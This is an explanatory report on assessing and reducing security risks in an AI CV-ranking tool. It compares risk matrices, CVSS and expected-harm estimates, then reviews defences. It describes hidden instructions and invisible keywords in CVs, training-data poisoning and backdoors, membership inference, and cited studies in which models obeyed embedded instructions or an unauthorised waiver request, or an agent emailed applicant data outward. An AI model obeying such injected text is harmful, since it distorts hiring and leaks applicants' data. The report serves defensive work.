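A systematic description also exposes gaps. None of the four attackers in the table wants to make the tool unavailable, yet someone could upload thousands of enormous documents on the closing day for applications. The table also omits misuse. For example, a recruiter might coax the model into guessing which applicants are pregnant, although the company built it to refuse. No attacker in the table steals an administrator's password either, so the company has to add the compromise of hosting infrastructure from its conventional security work. ANSSI names this as one of its main risk scenarios and calls it plausible and critical. The example includes only four threats to keep the arithmetic simple, but a real file would need these others.

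How much the attacker knows is often the most uncertain item. A "white-box" attacker has full knowledge of the system, a "black-box" attacker has little or none, and "grey-box" covers everything between. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, and white-box attacks as mainly a way of testing a system against the worst case. Secrecy about the system may delay an attack, but it is a weak reason for the company to rank that attack low, because the tool is built on a model that anyone can download. An applicant who finds out which model it is can practise on a copy. Attacks developed on one model also often work on another, and an attacker can learn about a hidden model by querying it.

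### What a risk matrix does to the order

Now the company has to estimate how likely each attack is and how many people it would wrongly affect. A person counts as wrongly affected if an attack distorts the ranking of their application or leaks their data. All the figures are invented:

- A is nearly certain to happen every year, and 20 people lose their rightful place to applicants who cheated.
- B has a 2% chance of happening in a given year. It would affect 8,000 people, about two months' applications, before the company noticed.
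- C has a 0.5% chance and would affect all 50,000 applicants of that year.
- D has a 3% chance and would expose the data of 5,000 people.

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The company uses five levels for each and multiplies the two levels to get a score. Likelihood is 1 for a yearly probability under 1%, 2 for 1 to 10%, 3 or 4 for 10 to 90%, and 5 for above 90%. Severity is based on the number of people wrongly affected, with 1 for fewer than 10, 2 for 10 to 99, 3 for 100 to 999, 4 for 1,000 to 9,999, and 5 for 10,000 or more. Alternatively, the company could multiply the probability itself by the number of people, which gives the expected number wrongly affected per year.

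| Threat | Matrix score | Expected people per year |
|---|---|---|
| A: hidden instructions | 5 × 2 = 10 | 20 |
| B: poisoned feedback | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2% × 8,000 = 160 |
| C: tampered component | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.5% × 50,000 = 250 |
| D: data leak | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3% × 5,000 = 150 |

The matrix ranks the hidden instructions first and the tampered component last, while the expected numbers put the tampered component first and the hidden instructions last. Of the six possible pairs among the four threats, the matrix ranks five in the wrong order and ties the sixth, so ordering each pair at random would probably have been more accurate.

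The arithmetic goes wrong because the levels form an ordinal scale, which shows that one item is higher than another but not by how much. Multiplying such levels therefore has no defined meaning, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains. In the example, A's likelihood level is 5 times C's, but its probability is about 200 times as high. C's severity level is 2.5 times A's, but it affects 2,500 times as many people. The matrix understates both differences, and the difference in severity by far more.

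A single cell can also contain very different risks. The cell that B and D share runs from a 1% chance of affecting 1,000 people to a 10% chance of affecting 9,999. The expected number of people affected ranges from 10 to about 1,000, but the score is always 8. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) calls this range compression. It calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly selected pairs of hazards. Decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. The ranking tool's threats follow this pattern, which is common in security because minor cheating takes little effort and a large attack takes a lot.

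Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues in which the quantities are known. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the ten-pound spill gets a higher severity rating and so ranks as the greater risk, even though the one-ounce spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

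Better colouring cannot remove every ranking error from a risk matrix. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) gives the geometrical reason. On a chart of probability against severity, risks with the same expected harm lie on a falling curve, while the cell borders are horizontal and vertical. If a red cell, for the highest risks, shares an edge with a green cell, for the lowest, the equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge passes through both cells. Some points in the green cell then lie above the curve and some in the red cell lie below it, so a risk rated "low" can be larger than one rated "high". To avoid this, a matrix needs at least one colour between red and green, but risks in the middle colour can still be ranked wrongly against the others. Many matrices do not meet even basic conditions. A review in JPT, a petroleum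 industry magazine, found that most of the papers it examined had coloured their matrices inconsistently.

A company that wants to keep the grid can still improve it considerably by making each level of likelihood cover a tenfold range, as the severity levels mostly do already: 1 for 0.1 to 1%, 2 for 1 to 10% and 3 for 10 to 100%. It would then add the levels instead of multiplying them, because each level represents a factor of ten and adding levels corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. A would score 3 + 2 = 5, and B, C and D would each score 6. This correctly puts A last and treats the other three as roughly equal, which is fair for expected numbers of 160, 250 and 150. The car industry's method for analysing safety hazards also adds ranks from logarithmic scales, according to Krisper, though he criticises it because a small change in a borderline rating can halve the development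 work a product needs, which gives engineers a reason to argue about such ratings.

People may misread even a well-designed risk matrix. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a study in which members of the public who compared risks using a redesigned grid, with cells that grow as the risk increases, answered 11 of 18 questions correctly. If each question offered two risks, guessing would have produced about nine correct answers.

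Cox concludes that organisations should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them, while Krisper would abandon them in favour of numerical estimates. A company using a matrix still has to estimate how likely rare attacks are, even though the usual defence of matrices is that nobody has good numbers for such attacks. To put C in the bottom row, the company had to judge that it was less likely than 1%. The matrix only makes that guess coarser and harder for an outsider to check. A matrix is still useful for a first pass through fifty possible threats, to set aside those that are both unlikely and mild. It also highlights A, which is happening now and which the company can probably do something about this month. It shouldn't be used to decide between the threats that remain.

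### Severity scores for vulnerabilities

Security teams can usually also use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the US non-profit FIRST, which scores a software weakness from 0 to 10. The score starts with base metrics, such as whether an attacker needs a login and how badly an attack would corrupt data. Threat metrics can then adjust the score as attacks change, and environmental metrics can adjust it for the organisation affected. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, provides the base metrics but not the other two. Its scores therefore show how severe a weakness is in general, without considering who might attack a particular system.

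For the ranking tool, CVSS leaves out most of what the AI Act is concerned with. Version 3.1 gives a score of 5.3, a medium severity, to an attack that corrupts some of the data and that anyone can carry out over the internet without a login, special conditions or help from a user. Hidden instructions in CVs arguably fit that description. The score would be the same whether the tool ranked 500 applications or 50,000, and whether they were for holiday jobs or permanent ones. The environmental metrics do not fill this gap well, because they concern the impact on a particular organisation, and the applicants are outside it.

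CVSS also handles AI-specific weaknesses poorly. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applied version 3.1 to systems based on language models. That version has no direct way to represent attacks that run up the computing bill or trap an AI agent in a loop, so the analysis approximated them with the ordinary metrics, and quite different attacks received similar values. According to *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for a composite AI risk score, CVSS also has no adjustment for AI-specific risks or for stages of a system's life. For example, a ranking model can become easier to fool after retraining, but its score would stay the same until someone reassessed it.

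The low CVSS scores for some attacks are a particular concern. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined flaws in "skills", add-on packages that extend what an AI agent can do. Supply-chain flaws had a mean CVSS base score of 2.30 and data exposure 1.84, the lowest of the seven kinds of flaw. An AI model acting as judge still marked both kinds as suspicious. The benchmark was partly meant to support using such a judge, so the disagreement alone doesn't prove CVSS wrong. But these categories are the closest to C and D, so a company that treated everything below 4 as minor could overlook the threat with the highest expected harm.

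Two scoring methods can also disagree about the same attacks, and the scores and labels from a single method can rank them differently. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated attacks on language-model systems with CVSS and with the Risk Rating method of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Under the OWASP method, one attack scored 33.1 and was labelled "medium", while another scored 32.1 but was labelled "high" because its impact was more serious. The score is approximately the product of likelihood and impact, but the label depends on the band into which each of them falls. The method therefore uses a risk matrix to assign its labels, and it has the same faults as any other matrix.

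OWASP has also tried to adapt CVSS to AI. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) reached version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it using ten risk-amplifying factors, a threat multiplier and a factor for existing mitigations. The documentation includes a caveat about the difference between ordinal and interval scales, which is the problem Krisper describes.

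AIVSS is for "agentic" systems, which pursue goals and act through external tools. The ranking tool reads documents and produces a list, so most of the ten factors may barely apply to it. They would matter more if the company let the tool email applicants and book interviews. AIVSS also builds on a CVSS score, so if that base score is misleading, part of the error carries over into the result.

CVSS and similar scoring systems are best for deciding which known software flaws to fix first, where thousands of organisations benefit from using the same scale. The provider of the ranking tool can use them for the web server and the database. For the four AI threats, a score may help describe how an attack works, but the provider still has to estimate the harm to people separately.

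### Estimating the probability of an attack

When there are few incidents to count, an attack-feasibility rating can estimate likelihood by measuring how difficult an attack would be. One version, in the car industry's cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need. For the ranking tool, an attacker could write hidden instructions in a few minutes with a word processor. Poisoning the feedback would take months and require a steady supply of excellent candidates. Tampering with a model would require technical skill, and the attacker would also have to get the company to choose the altered copy.

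The OWASP Risk Rating counts the attacker's skill as an obstacle, but CVSS doesn't. *LLM in the Middle* suggests that skill may no longer be much of an obstacle, since ready-made exploits and language models can supply the knowledge, and that the resources an attack needs may matter more. This seems plausible for A and D but less convincing for B, where the scarce resource is a few hundred good candidates, which no language model can provide.

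The probability of an attack depends on motive as well as feasibility, and it helps if the company combines the two explicitly. Attackers may ignore an easy attack that gains them nothing and attempt a difficult one if the reward is large. For example, a coaching firm might have to spend €20,000 to look for a reliable way of fooling the tool, with a 50% chance of success. If it could sell the trick to 50 customers for €200 each, its expected income would be 50% × €10,000 = €5,000, so it wouldn't bother. If a large employer then adopted the same tool, unchanged, and the number of potential customers rose to 500, the expected income would be €50,000 and the attack would be worth trying.

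Past frequency is therefore a misleading guide to attacks by an adversary who chooses targets. Attacks, unlike storms and power cuts, become more frequent when a system becomes a better target, so ten quiet years before the large employer arrived would be little help in predicting the eleventh. Attackers also respond to defences, which makes incident counts harder to interpret. If the company blocks white text and counts fewer incidents the following month, some applicants may have given up, while others may have switched to a trick that the filter doesn't catch.

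The records are also usually too short. Five years without a successful attack are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly probability as high as 45%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. To show at the same confidence level that the probability is below 0.5%, the company would need about 600 years without a successful attack. It could reach that total by pooling records from many companies, but only if they were all equally attractive to attackers. And a year with no recorded attack may include one that nobody noticed. This is a serious problem for B, where the only sign of an attack is that certain candidates do slightly better than they should.

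Other fields, such as weather forecasting, can check their ratings against events many times a year. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a coherent way to build and evaluate matrices for hazard warnings. The provider of the ranking tool, however, will probably never see C happen, so it can't check whether 0.5% was a good estimate. Incident records are still useful for A, which happens often enough to count. For the others, the provider can at best give its reasons and a range.

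### Expected harm and its limits

Using ranges instead of single figures makes the uncertainty visible. Krisper recommends estimating a plausible range for each factor and running a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random values from the ranges and calculates the harm each time. Suppose the company thinks the yearly probability of C is between 0.1% and 2%. The expected number of people is then between 50 and 1,000. If every doubling within the range is equally plausible, C exceeds B's figure of 160 in about 61% of the draws. The company can reasonably rank C first, but it should know that the odds of C being the larger risk are only somewhat better than even.

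An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. The four expected numbers add up to 580 people a year, but no single year would have that total. If the threats are independent, the only people affected in about 95% of years are the 20 harmed by hidden instructions. In any given year, there is a 5.4% chance that an attack affects at least 5,000 people, a 2.5% chance that at least 8,000 are affected and a 0.5% chance that at least 50,000 are. A loss exceedance curve plots the probability of exceeding each level of loss. It is more useful than the average if the company, or an authority, considers one disaster worse than many small injustices with the same total.

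Businesses often express expected loss in money, which works well enough for a stolen laptop but is harder to apply to an unfair rejection. If the rejection is priced at the salary the applicant would have earned, which is the obvious choice, then an injustice to someone applying for a €100,000 job counts five times as much as the same injustice to someone applying for a €20,000 job, even though the right not to suffer discrimination does not depend on pay. Setting a price would also imply that the company could compensate for discrimination against one group by saving enough money elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a right.

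Counting people avoids these problems but has its own. In the example, a leaked application counts the same as a distorted ranking. If the company decided that a leak was only a tenth as bad, D would fall from 150 to 15 and come last, and if it decided that a leak was twice as bad, D would rise to 300 and come first. That choice is a value judgement, which data cannot settle. A count also leaves out who is affected. If the altered model in C lowered the rankings of only applicants over 50, the count might be below 50,000, but the attack would be discriminatory and arguably worse.

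The companion draft from CEN-CENELEC has an annex on fundamental rights, with headings on how their protection varies and on criteria for accepting interference with them. Whatever the final text requires, the company should keep separate totals for distorted rankings and leaked data, and mark attacks that would mainly harm one group. It can then show an authority how the order of the risks changes under different weights, instead of hiding one set of weights in a formula.

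### Which measure to buy first

The threat with the highest expected harm is not necessarily the one on which the next euro achieves most. Suppose the company has found one measure for each threat, and that the measures don't overlap. It can divide the number of people each measure is expected to spare per year by the yearly cost:

| Measure against | People spared per year | Yearly cost | People spared per €1,000 |
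|---|---|---|---|
| B: poisoned feedback | 80 | €40,000 | 2.0 |
| A: hidden instructions | 15 | €10,000 | 1.5 |
| D: data leak | 75 | €60,000 | 1.25 |
| C: tampered component | 150 | €200,000 | 0.75 |

This gives a third order: B, A, D, C. The tampered component (C) has the highest expected harm but comes last because reducing that harm is expensive. Hidden instructions (A) come second because the fix is cheap. This is the right order for scheduling the work, because the company protects more people sooner by starting with the measures at the top.

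It's less reliable for spending a fixed budget. With €250,000, a company that goes down the list buys the measures against B, A and D for €110,000 and spares 170 people. The remaining €140,000 is too little for the measure against C. If the company skipped D, it could spend the full €250,000 on the measures against B, A and C and spare 245 people. When measures are expensive and can't be bought in part, the company should compare combinations of them.

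These results depend on the estimates, and the one for C is the weakest. The measure against C removes 60% of the risk. If the yearly probability is 2% instead of 0.5%, the measure spares 600 people, or 3.0 per €1,000, and moves from last place to first. If the probability is 0.1%, it spares 30 people, or 0.15 per €1,000, and looks like poor value. The company considered both probabilities plausible. The matrix scores also depend on where the probability bands begin and end. C scores 5 at 0.99%, but at 1% it scores 10 and ties with A for first place, although the risk has barely changed. An almost tenfold increase from 0.1% to 0.99% does not change the score.

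The company should therefore test which estimates could change a decision, for example by doubling and halving each one, and spend its time on those. Halving B's probability would reduce the measure against B to 1.0 person per €1,000, below A and D but still above C. The measure against A is worth buying either way, because it is cheap and incidents support the estimate. A week spent investigating where the pre-trained model came from would be worth more than another week refining the figure for hidden instructions.

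None of the three rankings determines when the company may stop adding measures. The companion draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no levels. The company should write down its criteria before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose ones that its tool already meets. Suppose it decides that no single attack may have more than a 0.1% yearly chance of wrongly affecting 10,000 people or more. The measure against C, the tampered component, reduces the probability from 0.5% to 0.2%, which is still above the limit. The company therefore has to do more about C, even though the matrix and the cost comparison both placed it last.

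## What can each layer of defence do?

The company behind the ranking tool has taken a first measure against threat C, the tampered component, but the risk is still above the company's own limit. It also has to deal with threats A, B and D. It can add measures at several points, including the login page, the model's supplier and the log that records each ranking. Filters, warnings and extra training make a model harder to fool, but in most tests from 2025 and 2026 some attacks still succeeded. Limits on what the model may do are more dependable, because ordinary software can enforce them however an applicant words a CV. They can't stop an applicant from claiming false qualifications, though, so the company needs both kinds of measure.

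### Access and the supply chain

The outermost layer is conventional IT security. *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), written for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, recommends treating AI security as an addition to it. For the ranking tool, conventional security includes two-step logins, encrypted storage, prompt software updates and accounts that allow only what each person's job requires. These measures can stop someone who guesses an administrator's password, and they make it harder to extract data through a stolen recruiter account. They do nothing against an applicant who cheats through an uploaded document, because the company invites those uploads.

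Access rights also matter inside the tool. A recruiter may ask for an assessment, but only certain managers may waive a job requirement. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested whether language models enforce that difference. They gave four models 56 CVs, along with a request from an unauthorised user to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models complied about 65% of the time. Adding rules on who may change what reduced that rate to 6%. Also marking the user's text, by replacing the spaces between words with a special character, reduced it to about 1%. With both measures, three of the four models still carried out every request from an authorised manager.

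The company doesn't have to accept even the 1%, because ordinary software, rather than a language model, can check whether a login belongs to a manager and refuse to record a waiver from anyone else. Roy and colleagues also conclude that the application has to enforce permissions for consequential actions, since a prompt can only describe those permissions.

A digital signature protects a pre-trained model on its way to the company. The publisher computes a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key. The company recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If someone has altered the copy on a download site, the check fails. The company should get the public key from a different source, because an attacker who controls the site could replace the key too. It should then keep the verified copy and build every later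 version of the tool from it.

A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the publisher's computers were secure or that the model learned from clean data. The company can ask the publisher for records of the training data, but the publisher of a free model may not provide any.

### Training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the data in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Earlier research assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text.

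Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

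The result also held for fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training in which a company adapts a finished model. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, a given number of poisoned examples worked about as well. Fine-tuning is the stage closest to what the ranking company does when it retrains on recruiters' decisions.

The figure of 250 does not transfer directly to the ranking tool. The backdoors produced gibberish, which is a crude effect, and the researchers did not test whether such backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows. In threat B, the agency also doesn't control the labels, so it might need more examples. But the finding does show that a percentage limit is unsafe. If no agency may supply more than 1% of the retraining data, one agency can still supply 500 of 50,000 applications, and that allowance grows with the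 business. A fixed cap, such as 50 applications per agency, avoids this problem.

To enforce a cap, the company needs provenance records, which show the agency, applicant and recruiter behind each training example. These records also make filtering more useful, because a phrase that appears in 300 applications is more suspicious if they all come from one agency than if they come from many sources. The filter will produce false alarms, since agencies often give their candidates the same template. An attacker can get around both measures by registering several agencies or by using a stylistic pattern instead of a fixed phrase.

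A stronger measure is to prevent any single source from influencing the whole model. Suppose the company divides its agencies into 11 groups, trains a separate version of the ranking model on each group's data, and uses the median of the 11 scores. An agency that poisons its own group's data corrupts only one version, and whatever score that version gives, the median will lie between the two middle scores of the ten clean versions. The company can prove this without knowing anything about the attack. However, the ranking becomes less accurate because each version learns from about an eleventh of the data. The proof also assumes that the agency is in only one group and that the pre-trained model on which all the versions are built is clean. If that model has a backdoor, all 11 versions may inherit it.

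### The model

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. At each step, the developer searches for the permitted change to an input that causes the largest error, then adjusts the model to reduce that error. In symbols, the developer looks for the parameters *θ* that minimise E[max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)], where *x* is an input, *y* is the right answer and *L* measures the error. The maximum is over all permitted changes *δ*, and E is the average over the training examples. The model learns to resist the permitted changes but may stay vulnerable to others. For a photograph, the developer can define the permitted changes as tiny changes to each pixel. Defining them for a CV is much harder, because one added word can change what the document means.

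For text, developers therefore often train on examples of manipulation instead. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, took 10,000 ordinary conversations, inserted an unrelated instruction into each, and trained a model to report the foreign instruction instead of following it. They then tested it on CV screening, using 150 pairs of real job postings and professional profiles, and compared it with a one-sentence warning in the prompt. An attack succeeded if the candidate's rating improved:

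| Manipulation | No defence | Warning | Extra training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Hidden false experience | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Hidden keywords | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Altered job requirements | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |

The two defences work better together, but even then the hardest attack succeeds about four times in ten. Both defences also harm honest applicants: Mu and colleagues report that the warning increased false rejections by 12.5% and the extra training by 10.4%. For a system whose main risk is unfair rejection, this is a serious harm, and the company would have to count it when comparing measures.

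The choice of model and settings can matter more than either defence. In the same study, attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded about 95% of the time with minimal reasoning and about 20% of the time with lengthy reasoning. Newer models have since replaced those of 2025, so the company can't rely on these figures for its own model. But they do show that switching to a faster setting to save money could undo much of the company's security work.

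Certified robustness goes further than adversarial training because it proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the result. One method makes the decision many times on random parts of the input and takes a majority vote. Suppose a program judges whether an applicant is suitable from a random 50 words of a 500-word CV, and repeats this thousands of times. If the applicant changes five words, about 41% of the samples will include at least one of them. So if more than 91% of samples from the original CV led to "unsuitable", a majority still will, whatever the five new words are.

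The guarantee disappears quickly as the attacker changes more words. With ten changed words, about 65% of the samples contain at least one of them, so the attacker might control the majority and the program can't certify the result. A hidden instruction can easily be longer than ten words. The program also has to assess every honest applicant from a tenth of their CV, which would make it much less accurate. Certified robustness is therefore a poor fit for the ranking tool. It suits systems where a realistic attack is a small, measurable change, such as slight interference with a sensor reading.

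Differential privacy is a guarantee about confidentiality. It limits how much one person's record can affect the trained model, and therefore how much anyone can learn about that record from the model. A training method *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

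A smaller *ε* means stronger privacy, and *δ* is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. Developers usually achieve this by capping how much each record can influence each training step and adding random noise.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker accepts a 1% rate of false alarms. With *ε* = 1 and a negligible *δ*, the attacker can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of the applications that were in the data, because e¹ ≈ 2.7. With *ε* = 8, e⁸ is almost 3,000 and the guarantee permits nearly any rate of success. A provider's claim to use differential privacy is therefore hard to assess without the value of *ε*.

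The noise reduces accuracy and tends to hide rare patterns first, so applicants with unusual careers may get worse rankings. The guarantee also weakens for groups of records. Someone with five applications in the data gets a guarantee of 5*ε* instead of *ε*, unless the company treats all five as one record. For the same reason, differential privacy with *ε* = 1 gives no useful protection against an agency that poisons 300 records. Differential privacy also covers only the training the company applies it to, so personal data in the downloaded model stays as exposed as before.

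### Inputs and outputs

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden content in about 1%. In more than 90% of these cases, the hidden content included no instructions, only skills, job titles or invented experience that would help the applicant match the job description. Applicants have done this since at least 2019, before language models were common in screening, when they were presumably targeting keyword search.

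Defences that look for instructions therefore miss most of the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden content. PromptGuard found 5 and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but only 0.9% of the CVs it flagged had been manipulated, which means it flagged over 9,000 of the 10,000.

Detectors that look for hidden text did much better. One checks font size, colour and how much ink each piece of text leaves on the page, then has a language model judge anything suspicious. Another has a model compare an image of the page with the text the software extracted.

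| Detector | Precision | Time per CV | Cost per CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, then a language model | 86.1% | 1.35 seconds | $0.0001 |
| Comparison of page image and text | 92.7% | 24.82 seconds | $0.0134 |

For 50,000 applications a year, the rule-based detector would cost about $5 and the image comparison about $670. If the ranking tool's applicants resembled those in the study, the rule-based detector would flag about 640 CVs, about 90 of them wrongly. False alarms in the study were typically caused by decorative text and leftovers from document conversion. The company should therefore send flagged CVs to a recruiter instead of rejecting them.

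Passing on only the CV's visible text avoids most of the detection problem, because it removes hidden instructions and hidden keywords whether or not the program identifies them as an attack. Manipulation in the visible text remains, but a recruiter who opens the CV has some chance of noticing it.

The company can then put the applicant's text between markers and instruct the model to treat everything between them as information only. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compared this separation with filtering on 72 manipulated CVs. Removing known instruction phrases left 61.1% of attacks effective, removing invisible content left 33.3%, a full set of filters left 16.7%, and separation alone left none.

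That last result is much weaker than it looks. Barach tested a simulated screener whose rules prevent it from obeying text between the markers, so separation could not have failed. Barach acknowledges that a real model will respect the markers only partly, but argues that separation should still rank ahead of filtering. The simulation can't establish this either, because it assumes that separation works. It is more informative about filters, which missed attacks that Barach had reworded to avoid them.

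Tests on real models support separation, with exceptions. Roy and colleagues placed instructions in CVs and found that three of four models frequently obeyed them when the prompt had no protection. They report that compliance across the study fell from about 96% to below 6% with effective separation. A warning alone stopped every attack they tried on GPT-OSS-120B, but Nemotron-3-Ultra still obeyed some embedded instructions even when the prompt had a warning and marked the CV text. Because results vary by model, the company has to measure how well separation works on the one it uses.

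Filters can also make a system worse at its normal work. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, the filter PIGuard stopped every attack from a fixed list against the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, and 13.2% of the time on banking tasks. The fixed attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time without any filter, so a company using PIGuard would lose many completed tasks in exchange for protection that an adaptive attacker can largely get around.

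An output filter can accept only a score from 0 to 100 and qualifications from a fixed list, and discard anything else the model writes. An attacker then can't make the tool print another applicant's CV or its hidden instructions. The scores can still reveal whether someone is in the training data, but query limits slow this attack. Suppose a thief with a recruiter's login needs 20 trial CVs to test one person. Testing 5,000 people would take 100,000 CVs, or 2,000 days if the account can upload only 50 a day by hand. Real applications arrive through the job page and don't count towards the limit.

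The limit is much less useful against a recruiter curious about one colleague, because 20 trials fit easily into a day. Showing broad bands instead of exact scores would help, since the bands would often hide small differences between trial CVs. A thief with ten stolen accounts would need 200 days instead of 2,000, so the company should also look for many nearly identical CVs across accounts.

### The permissions given to the model

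A hiring tool that rarely fails can still be insecure because it faces many attempts to trick it. If 500 applicants a year each try a trick with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Training the model further may reduce the 1%, but the company can't know by how much for tricks that nobody has tried yet. Removing the model's access to email is a simpler way to prevent it from emailing applicants' data to a stranger, and it works whatever a CV says.

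*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) turns this idea into a principle for agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Results from *AutoDojo* also suggest that leaving fewer decisions to the model helps. With no defence in place, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7% of banking cases where the user left the choice of action most open, and in 13.9% of those where the user specified the task fully.

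Some tasks need both untrusted documents and powerful tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), handles them by dividing the work. Suppose the company let the tool invite the ten best applicants to an interview:

1. A planning model sees only the recruiter's request. It writes a short program that fetches the ranking, takes the top ten and sends each the standard invitation.
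2. A separate, quarantined model reads the CVs. It can return values, such as a list of qualifications, but it can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks the company's security rules before each action.

An instruction in a CV to forward the applicant list can't add that step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without any CV in its input. This protection doesn't depend on a model detecting the attack.

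CaMeL depends on keeping instructions and data separate throughout the system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' information from a database that contained a malicious instruction. The coordinating agent safely handled the instruction as data, but then included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' information to an outside address. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and uses software to keep any value that came from a tool out of the instruction channel.

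They measured security with 949 attack cases for each of five models, and usefulness with 112 industrial tasks from another benchmark:

| Protection | Successful attacks, average | Fall in tasks completed, all five models | Fall in tasks completed, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 points | 14.3 points |

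Results for unprotected systems varied widely around the average, from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to 0.0% for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because the benchmark may lack attacks that would work on it. The zero for multi-CaMeL deserves more confidence because it follows from how the software handles instructions and is consistent with the tests. Multi-CaMeL still has a considerable drawback, though it was smaller for stronger models.

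The protection can reduce performance more when the agent has to react to what it sees. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner has to prepare for every likely situation in advance, without seeing the screen. The protected system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard benchmark. An attacker could still influence which of the prepared steps the agent took, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice.

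This limitation applies generally, because separating instructions from data does not ensure that the data is true. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that leading defences reduced the success rate of injected instructions to between 0.0% and 0.7%, while false data disguised as trusted data succeeded up to 50% of the time.

CaMeL would stop instructions in a CV from sending emails but not from raising that CV's score. The second problem matters more for the ranking tool, because the main harm is a wrong ranking, and the ranking depends on information from the quarantined model. The company can limit this problem with two design choices. First, the model processes each CV separately, so a manipulated CV can change only its own result. If the model compared 200 CVs in one prompt, one manipulated CV could also change the results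 of the other 199. Second, the model only extracts qualifications, and a fixed formula scores them.

With both choices in place, an applicant who fully controls the model's output can at most claim every qualification on the list. An applicant could do the same by lying on an ordinary CV, and recruiters already check for this, for example by asking for certificates before an interview. The company can also require the extraction program to quote the passage of the visible CV that supports each qualification, and use ordinary software to check that the passage exists. However, the fixed formula will undervalue good candidates whose experience doesn't fit the list.

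### Human review

Recruiters can catch errors that no program recognises, but only if they have something to check the system's output against. Roy and colleagues say reviewers need the source evidence, a defined task and the authority to act on discrepancies. They also cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of the people reviewing them. A recruiter who sees "ranked 480th of 500" before opening the CV therefore cannot check the ranking independently.

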